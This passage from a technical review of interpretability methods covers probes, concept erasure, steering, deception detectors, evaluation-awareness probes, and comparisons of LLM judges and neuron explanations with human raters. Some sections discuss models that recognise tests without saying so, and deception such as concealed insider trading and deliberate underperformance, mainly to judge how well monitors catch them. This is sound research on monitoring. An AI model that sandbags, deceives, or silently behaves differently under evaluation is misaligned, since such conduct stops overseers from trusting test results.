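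Another version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. It gave similar codelengths. For probes on layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for random tags.

Codelength also helps distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, on which probes can still be accurate. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, a part-of-speech probe on layer 1 was still 95.7% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The codelengths differed much more clearly, at 294 kilobits with random weights and 192 with trained ones.

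### Usable information

Another approach is to fix in advance what kind of probe may do the reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without the activation X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest loss achievable with X. The difference between them is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and R² multiplied by the variance of the target Y if V contains only linear regressions.

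Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from them. Decrypting the messages adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes their information usable.

A network can also make information more usable from one layer to the next. In an earlier example, the label was 1 when exactly one of two numbers, a and b, was 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the label has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A linear probe on a and b can't get its average loss below 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero. Once a layer adds a number c, which is 1 only when a and b are both 1, a linear probe can use the whole bit.

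Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. With a sufficiently restricted V, the estimate of usable information has a guaranteed error bound, and the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what an activation adds beyond some other variable, such as the first word of the text, which matters in one of the experiments below.

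### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argue for powerful ones. In information-theoretic terms, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns a task and an activation that encodes the answer. They object that probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also point out that control tasks are very unlike real linguistic tasks, because the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that gives a word like "love" the same tag every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb.

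Both sides are partly right, because they are testing different claims. A test of whether information is present should use the strongest probe available, since a weak one might miss it. Testing whether the information is easy to extract requires limiting the probe or measuring the effort extraction takes. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information more accessible, and they call for a precise definition of ease. Codelength and usable information each provide one.

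We still have to choose V, the family of probes. A linear probe is a reasonable approximation of what the next layer can read, because a transformer block begins by normalising the activation and multiplying it by matrices. But the rest of the block isn't linear, so a network could well use information that a linear probe misses. Testing whether the network uses what the probe does find requires an intervention.

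### Removing a direction

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from every activation, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from its altered final activations.

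Any large change to an activation can do damage, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before either change.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Directions removed | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
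| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, even though a probe could read it quite well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the phrase-start information lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a slightly larger drop than removing random directions caused.

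The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across their six properties, but six is too few to rule out a correlation.

*LEACE* (2023) shows that this much removal is unnecessary. It proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Removing a single direction is therefore enough for a property with two classes. The method also finds the smallest change that equalises the averages.

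In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, sports bats averaged (1, 0) and animal bats averaged (−1, 0), and the two numbers were correlated. Setting x1 to zero would equalise the averages, but it would also discard the part of x1 that x2 can predict. *LEACE* instead subtracts the discriminant's score, x1 − 0.8·x2, from x1:

(x1, x2) → (0.8·x2, x2)

Both classes now average (0, 0). The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting x1 to zero. The probe's weights determine how much to subtract, and the difference between the class means determines the direction. This is the same distinction as the one between filters and patterns.

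*LEACE* repeated the experiment on part-of-speech information in BERT and removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. Removal had its greatest effect at layer 6 with the older method, but the smaller edit had little effect before layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. Much of the damage seen with the older method probably came from removing other useful information.

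The edit is small enough to apply to every layer at once. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information from all layers raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. But a cruder method of removing the same information raised the loss to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method.

Erasing a property from a network's activations can't settle whether the network uses it. If the output changes, the cause may be something correlated with the property that the edit also removed. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving BERT the correct labels for the property and retraining its output layer. This restored most of the lost accuracy, except for grammatical relations. If the output doesn't change, the network may have used the information before the point of the edit, or it may be using a nonlinear form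 that the edit didn't remove.

The linear guarantee doesn't extend to ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank most positives above the negatives when both classes have the same average. Suppose every negative scores 0, nine positives score 1 and one positive scores −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

### Adding a direction

The opposite test, called steering, adds a direction to the activations and checks whether the property appears in the output:

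h′ = h + c · d

Here d is the direction and c is the strength of the push. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering direction is the same operation as erasure with *LEACE* if the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the bat example the numbers are correlated, so the two edits differ.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. They found a direction that steers the model very well by taking the difference between its mean activations on prompts that described an evaluation and on prompts that described real use. On a set of harmful requests, adding this direction raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share rose from 15% to 38% when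 the direction was added and fell to 1% when it was subtracted.

The same direction did no better than chance as a probe on WildChat. Its AUROC for predicting which prompts would produce the symbol was 0.477, with a 95% interval from 0.442 to 0.512. The comparison isn't exact, because the steering changed six layers at once and the probe read only one. But a direction can steer the output without predicting it. Suppose a later layer responds to x1 + x2, and x2 hardly varies in ordinary text. Adding to x2 will change the output, but reading x2 will hardly help predict it. So successful steering shows that the network can respond to a direction, not that the direction normally drives its behaviour.

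A direction can also detect a property well but explain little of the model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in six models, with a peak AUROC above 0.70. But the probe's score for a prompt was barely related to whether the model would talk about being tested; its correlation with an LLM judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

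### Deception probes on new data

A monitor doesn't need to explain the network, but it must work on conversations its developer never collected. Deception probes show how hard this is. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to activations from simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe's task was to classify which instruction the model had received. The statement's wording was the same in both cases, and the researchers excluded the last five tokens, so the probe couldn't separate the two cases by detecting whether the statement was true.

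*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on much more realistic deception, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. But it also flagged some honest answers, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play. The probes may be detecting departures from plain factual writing as well as intent to deceive.

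Natarajan and colleagues repeated the method on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, with ten test sets. They also tried prompts about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC for some of the sets.

| Test set | Original prompts | Best specialised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
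| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, but nobody would know to reverse them without labels from the new setting. The specialised results are too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose the best of many prompts for each set. When they used separate data to choose a single prompt for all the sets, the average rose only to 0.721.

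The activations almost certainly contained the information, because linear probes trained on part of a test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases. Probes trained on one kind of data failed to transfer to another. Among 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained under 3%.

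Other studies have tested probes on unfamiliar lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small nonlinear probes to detect lies by four language models. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, larger probes did better, but access to more of a model's layers did not always help. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that of three probes tested on a benchmark of lies about hazardous knowledge, only one, which was trained on that benchmark, could detect them.

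*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual category of lies scored only about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods, but a probe trained on all the categories together did well on every one. A direction that works broadly can therefore exist even if training on a single category doesn't find it.

A drop in performance shows that a probe relied on something other than deception, but not what it relied on. To identify such shortcuts, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets in which truth and a suspected shortcut predict opposite labels. In one, the model must answer a sum in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that detects obedience will label the correct answer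 a lie and the wrong one honest. In another, a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so falsehoods become more likely than truths. In the last, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests for known shortcuts on eight published probes, and each probe failed at least one. They then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including examples where the true answer conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. This suggests that the training data was a bigger problem than the linear form of the probes. The new probe could still rely on a shortcut that the tests don't cover.

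They also had to decide what counts as a lie. If a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, they call it a lie, because the model's default assistant persona would say otherwise. Someone else might reasonably call it acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a common obstacle to collecting examples of strategic deception. The choice of definition affects any reported error rate, since a probe that doesn't flag role-play as lying is wrong only under the first definition.

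### Unspoken awareness of tests

Knowing whether a model recognises tests is especially important when it no longer mentions them. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

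Donnelly and colleagues' symbol labels each prompt, so they could measure how well existing probes detect this kind of awareness. The table compares the best of their ten probes, one of the six fitted to reasoning texts, with the direction that steered so well. Both read the activation just before the model began its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Best probe overall | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|
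| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The median of 0.661 is a high estimate because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of several positions. Even so, this probe did no better than guessing on two of the four benchmarks.

On BBH, the probe's AUROC of 0.931 was lower than the 0.973 achieved by predicting the symbol from the first word of the prompt, which was always either "Answer" or "Make". A conditional measure of usable information, with the first word as the baseline, would have exposed this. The probe's score was also unstable, falling to 0.427 when the same direction was tested on BBH at the start of the model's reasoning.

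Other readouts did little better. The best of 22 readouts based on the Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens, had a median of 0.717, and the best activation oracle reached 0.632. Apart from the retraining, the task was easy, because the model mostly responded to obvious signs of a test, such as multiple-choice formats. A real model with subtler reasons to suspect it was being tested could be harder to read.

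### Sparse autoencoder features

If probes fail because they rely on shortcuts, building them from features that people can inspect might help. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept. A probe could then use a few relevant concepts instead of the activation's 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

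Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic probe to them. To avoid favouring the new method, they first used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, then measured whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options improved the test results.

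With plenty of balanced data, a researcher who could also choose sparse autoencoder probes would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. Sparse autoencoder features also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were deliberately wrong, the features showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

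The most relevant test used eight tasks with shifted data, such as text translated into another language, and sparse autoencoder probes often did worse on them than logistic regression. One probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", partly relied on a feature for objects used in scientific experiments. Removing irrelevant features raised its AUROC on shifted data by 0.024. So readable features can help find a fault in a probe, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that improved versions of ordinary methods could detect similar problems. Their study doesn't rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders, and newer autoencoders may do better.

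### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The activation contains the information | A strong probe beats guessing on held-out examples; a baseline without the network shows how much the activation adds | Assuming that the network learned something because the information is there |
| The information is easy to extract | A control task, a codelength, or usable information for a stated type of probe | Crediting the network with what a large probe learned by itself |
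| The network uses it | Removing it changes the output more than removing random directions does, and adding it has the expected effect | Inferring use from probe accuracy, or normal use from successful steering |
| The probe works on new data | Newly labelled examples from other sources, including some where likely shortcuts give the wrong answer | Relying on held-out examples from the training source, or on one impressive benchmark |

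## Agreement between automated readouts and people

Testing a probe on new data requires new labels, which usually come from people. Human judgement is also the main alternative to a probe, since a reviewer could often do the same job by hand. Disagreements between people and automated readouts are therefore hard to interpret, because human judgement is both the alternative and the standard for evaluation.

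### What a probe inherits from its labels

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 sentences about bats and mistakes 50 sports bats for animals, all in sentences that mention dusk. A probe can learn to make the same mistakes. It would then score 100% against the reviewer's labels despite being wrong about 50 sentences, while a readout that got every sentence right would score 95%.

If the reviewer instead makes 50 random slips, nothing in the sentences predicts them. With enough examples, fitting mostly averages the slips out, and the probe may be more accurate than the reviewer. You can't detect this by testing against the reviewer's labels, because even a perfect probe would appear wrong 5% of the time. Taking the median of several raters' labels removes much of the random error but keeps any mistake that most of them share.

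How far to trust human judgements also depends on what people are judging. Careful human judgement is a reasonable standard for labelling text, because anyone who doubts a label can reread the text and argue about it. But nobody can look at 4,096 activations and see whether they represent a bat. A person who names what part of a network responds to, or claims that a model recognised a test, is guessing, and others can check the guess only through its consequences. Human judgement of internal states is therefore just another readout, as in Byrnes's comparison.

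### Two language models and eight people rate summaries

Ratings of news summaries allow an unusually full comparison, because experts, crowd workers, language models and probes have all rated the same texts. The texts come from SummEval, a public dataset in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 articles, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Three experts with a background in summarization research and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

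- coherence: the sentences connect and build on each other
- consistency: nothing contradicts the article
- fluency: the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance: the summary keeps the important content

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges rated the same summaries. The judges were versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters each. Each prompt contained one criterion, a description of its five levels, the summary and, for every criterion except fluency, the article. The researchers calculated each score by averaging the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to those tokens, and rounding the result. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5 give an average of 4.2 and a score of 4.

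They also saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would write its rating, from layer 53 (of 62 in Gemma and 64 in Qwen). A sparse autoencoder converted each activation into a list of features. For each criterion, they kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated high or on summaries they had rated low. This left between 42 and 87 features. The probe computed one weighted sum of these features and used four learned cut-offs to convert the sum into one of the five ratings.

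The researchers chose the features and fitted the probes on 1,280 summaries, using the experts' median rating as the label, and tested the probes on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts' median, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that penalizes larger rating differences more. The last two columns cover all 1,600 summaries. "One expert" is the average agreement between each expert and the median of the other two.

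| Criterion | Gemma's score | Probe on Gemma | Qwen's score | Probe on Qwen | One expert | Crowd median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.749 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 | 0.571 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.416 | 0.06 |

In seven of eight cases, the probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The exception is Gemma on consistency, where the judge's score was better by 0.082. The two gains on relevance are small enough to be due to chance, so the probes were clearly better in five cases. Probes on the raw activations did almost as well as those on selected features, so the advantage doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder.

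On coherence, both probes agreed with the three experts more closely than a single expert agreed with the other two. This doesn't show that the probes are better than an expert, because the test was slightly easier for them. They were compared with the median of three ratings, which is less noisy than the median of two used for each expert.

### Why fluency went so badly

Despite an alpha of −0.419 for fluency, Gemma ranked the summaries somewhat similarly to the experts. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on whether two raters put pairs in the same order, was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. The negative alpha therefore does not mean that Gemma gave higher ratings to the badly written summaries. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma gave the same rating as the experts to only 13% of them, usually because its own was lower.

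A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the experts give nine summaries a 5 and a tenth a 4, while a judge gives the nine a 3 and the tenth a 2. The order is identical, but every pair of ratings differs by 2. Using squared distances, the observed disagreement is 4 and the disagreement expected by chance is 2.295, so

alpha = 1 − 4/2.295 = −0.74

A probe fitted to the experts' ratings learns that they nearly always give a 5. The judge did not have this information, so some of the probe's advantage must come from it. Haldar and colleagues therefore fitted a similar probe using only the judge's five output probabilities as input. On fluency, this raised alpha to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen. About 80% of Gemma's improvement and 70% of Qwen's thus required only some examples of how the experts use the scale, with no access to activations.

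The remaining gaps, 0.178 and 0.208, are the real evidence that the activations contain information missing from the scores. They are several times larger than the uncertainty from resampling the test summaries, but they may be somewhat inflated because the baseline seems weak. In four of the six cases outside fluency, fitting a probe to the output gave lower agreement than simple rounding, so a better method could probably get higher agreement from the same five probabilities.

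The probes could also have taken a shortcut. A probe on 13 surface properties, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases, reached an alpha of at most 0.138, so simple features of style don't explain the results. Recognising which of the 16 systems wrote a summary might explain more, because system identity accounts for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings and every system's summaries appear in both the training and test sets. The researchers argue that a probe relying on identity would predict all four criteria about equally well, whereas features chosen for one criterion always worked better for it than features pooled from all four. But a system can be fluent and inaccurate, so identity could help differently on each criterion. Keeping a few systems out of the training data would show whether the probes rely on identity.

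Whether the judges use these features when they produce a score is a separate question, which the researchers leave to later work.

### Which people to believe

The judges' low fluency scores may be correct under SummEval's definition of fluency, which has raters look for formatting problems and capitalization errors. All the summaries in the dataset are in lowercase. Haldar and colleagues gave the judges this definition and suspect that the wording contributed to the low scores. If so, the judges applied the definition as written, while the experts sensibly ignored the missing capitals because every summary lacked them. That would explain why the probe did better, since it learned how the experts score in practice.

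The crowd workers disagreed with the experts even more than the models did, except on fluency, where Gemma disagreed with them about as much. But the crowd workers initially agreed with each other more than the experts did. SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round, which rose to 0.71 after a second round of corrections. Anyone choosing a reference group after the first round by agreement alone would have chosen the crowd workers.

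The crowd workers seem to have agreed because they were rating something simpler. Their ratings on the four criteria were nearly interchangeable, with an average alpha of 0.45 between criteria. The experts' average was 0.05, since they often rated a summary high on one criterion and low on another. A probe fitted to the crowd's fluency ratings might therefore have learned a general impression of quality rather than fluency, and it would still have passed a test against more crowd ratings.

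There are good reasons to prefer the experts' ratings here, but the probe results don't provide any of them. A probe's agreement of 0.6 with the experts is evidence about the experts' standard. Haldar and colleagues note that this standard comes from a small group rating English news summaries, and they recommend checking such a probe again before using it on other kinds of text.

### Relevance of search results

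A study of search results found no such consistent advantage for probes. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) asked six language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. Human assessors had already graded the same 11,386 query-passage pairs. The researchers fitted linear probes to the activation at the last token of the prompt and used held-out queries to choose the layer. They tested the probes only on other queries absent from the training data, a stricter separation than in the summary study.

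The table gives agreement with the human assessors as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Any relevance" counts grades of 1 and above as positive, and "clear relevance" counts only grades of 2 and 3. The assessors gave 68% of the pairs a grade of 0.

| Model | Share the model graded 0 | Any relevance, probe | Any relevance, stated | Clear relevance, probe | Clear relevance, stated |
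|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.272 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38% | 0.364 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24% | 0.346 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.168 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 28% | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.165 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23% | 0.331 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.182 |

The probe was better than the stated answer at both thresholds for Llama, Aya and Gemma, and worse at both for Qwen2.5. For the other two Qwen models, the better method depended on the threshold. Most of the differences for the Qwen models were no larger than the variation between groups of queries.

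The probes for "any relevance" all scored between 0.33 and 0.38, while the stated answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. So the models seem to differ less in what a probe can read than in how they use the scale. The stated answers were worst in the models that called the fewest passages irrelevant, which looks like the same problem as with fluency. Bernardelle and colleagues compared the probes with the stated answers without first fitting those answers to the human scale. In the summary study, that control removed most of the probes' apparent advantage on fluency, and it might do the same here.

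People usually collect relevance grades to rank competing search engines, and a readout can rank the engines well even if many of its individual grades are wrong. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probes' grades generally produced an overall ranking closer to the official one than the grades the models stated, though the stated grades sometimes matched the top few places better.

### Naming what a feature responds to

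People in the summary and search studies rated texts that anyone can reread, whereas a feature's name describes something inside the network. In the summary study, Haldar and colleagues looked up their 140 selected Gemma features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, and found explanations for 113. The largest recognisable groups were about numbers (36 features) and computer code (21). Only a few explanations, such as "errors and mistakes", were clearly related to judging a summary.

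The explanations may still be right. A small language model wrote them after reading the passages of ordinary web text that activated each feature most. The probes read the features just as the judge was about to produce a number, so it makes sense that many of the features respond to numbers. An explanation that fits a feature on web text can be of little help in understanding what the feature does in a particular task.

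Until 2023, researchers mostly named features by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. A neuron here is a single number in a feed-forward block, which researchers can follow from token to token. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
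2. GPT-4 then gets only this explanation and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the explanation's score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five tokens of "The baseball bat broke." are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. If the explanation is "bats", the simulator might predict exactly these numbers, giving a correlation of 1. If the explanation is "baseball", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0, which lowers the correlation to 0.61. Halving all the predictions wouldn't change either value, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

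The researchers also hired contractors to write explanations, and GPT-4's were worse than the contractors', according to OpenAI's announcement. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15 for GPT-4's explanations and low scores for the human ones too. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI considered most of those neurons uninteresting.

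A low score may mean that the explanation is bad or that the simulator misapplied a good one. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulation. Scores can also be low because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. The contractors' low scores suggest that this last problem was common, since better-written explanations alone did not solve it.

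### What a prediction score misses

The score would be a poor measure if text that only a language model can use scored well. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people which explanations they preferred, and people tended to choose those with higher scores. But people can't see a neuron's activity on texts they aren't shown, so they can't catch errors that appear only on those texts.

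**Weaker activations.** Explanations of a neuron are usually based only on the inputs that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect these inputs account for in the image classifier ResNet-50. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing when it was highly active and to dog-like animals when it was less active, so an explanation based on the top images would have left out the dogs.

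An explanation can fit every excerpt in a test and still be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a given concept and on no others. By this standard, even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also showed little sign that they had the causal role the explanations implied.

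Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal score of their own. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures the change in the network's output:

score = 1 − (change using simulated activations ÷ change using the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation changes nothing and scores 1, while one no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation.

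GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated them. Oikarinen and Weng warn that if one model does both jobs, it can make the same mistake about a concept in each and still get a high score. They recommend using a different model for each job and choosing a simulator whose predictions resemble a person's.

### A score without reading the explanation

Simulation is slow, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline with five ways to score explanations that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, a program marks some of the tokens, and the model decides whether they fit the explanation. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, so a model that guesses at random would score about 50%.

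Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule could pass Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 without the explanation. The program had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where a feature was active and 3.6 in the others. Chen's rule was given the number of marks the program put in each inactive passage of a test, and it answered "yes" whenever a passage had a different number. Its balanced accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the explanations. A version of the rule that had to infer the number from the marks reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

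The data from Bills and colleagues had a similar flaw. Their files list the excerpts with the highest activations first. On a sample of 400 neurons, predictions from a rule that used only the order of the excerpts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is probably a little too high.

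When Chen removed the clue from the marks, the accuracy of the one scorer tested stayed the same, so these results don't show that the language models relied on the clue. Nor is there evidence that published rankings of explanations are wrong. Explanations also helped in a cleaner test, with passages cut at random points. One simulator's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's explanation. But 84% accuracy means little if counting marks achieves 97%. Chen recommends reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, which serves much the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

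### Recent comparisons with human raters

Since 2023, language models have mostly caught up with people at writing explanations, at least in small tests. EleutherAI, which built the cheaper scoring pipeline, found that explanations by language models were similar to those by people. MAIA, a system described by Atkinson and Feucht, can generate or edit images and observe how a neuron responds, rather than only read a list of examples. In a test on neurons that researchers had built to have a known function, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people with the same tools.

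*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the language model Gemma with 16 people on two sparse autoencoder features from a vision model. Gemma scored higher overall, even though it worked from captions instead of the images and had to predict activations on a finer scale. Most of the people correctly identified the concepts, "branches" and "water", but had more trouble predicting the activations. Seven of the 16 were also better than Gemma at recognising when a feature was not active at all. With only two features, this is weak evidence that Gemma interprets features better than people do, and its higher score may only reflect more consistent numerical estimates.

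Other studies have tested whether a language model can replace people as the scorer. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators repeat the automated procedure on 30 features, each making 450 predictions of whether a feature was active. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the more useful figure because some of the matching answers may be due to chance, as with the two reviewers of the bat sentences. It suggests that the model is a reasonable substitute for people when comparing averages over many features, but is less reliable for judging a particular feature.

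*From Input to Output* (2026) had two interpretability researchers independently rate the plausibility of explanations for 40 features. They agreed on whether the explanation was acceptable for 37 of the 40 (kappa 0.83), and an automated score agreed with one researcher on 38 features and with the other on 37. The researchers agreed less when they went beyond plausibility and classified how a feature's inputs relate to its effects on the output, with only 70% agreement (kappa 0.58). Agreement that an explanation is plausible also does not establish that it is true.

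Human raters also tend to see the same narrow evidence as the models. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation describes them. Suppose a neuron responds to baseball bats and its top ten images all contain one. Raters would approve "baseball bat", but also "sports equipment" and even "object". To rule out the broader explanations, they would need to see images of other objects that don't activate the neuron.

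Most images contain neither the concept nor anything else that activates the neuron, so showing people a random sample would be wasteful. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) instead selects informative images more often. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts a tenth as much, so the estimate still applies to all images. This cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 30. The study also combined several people's ratings using a statistical model of their errors, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. With these savings, people can test an explanation on the full range of a neuron's activity, including the weaker activations where Oikarinen and Weng found most of the neuron's effect.

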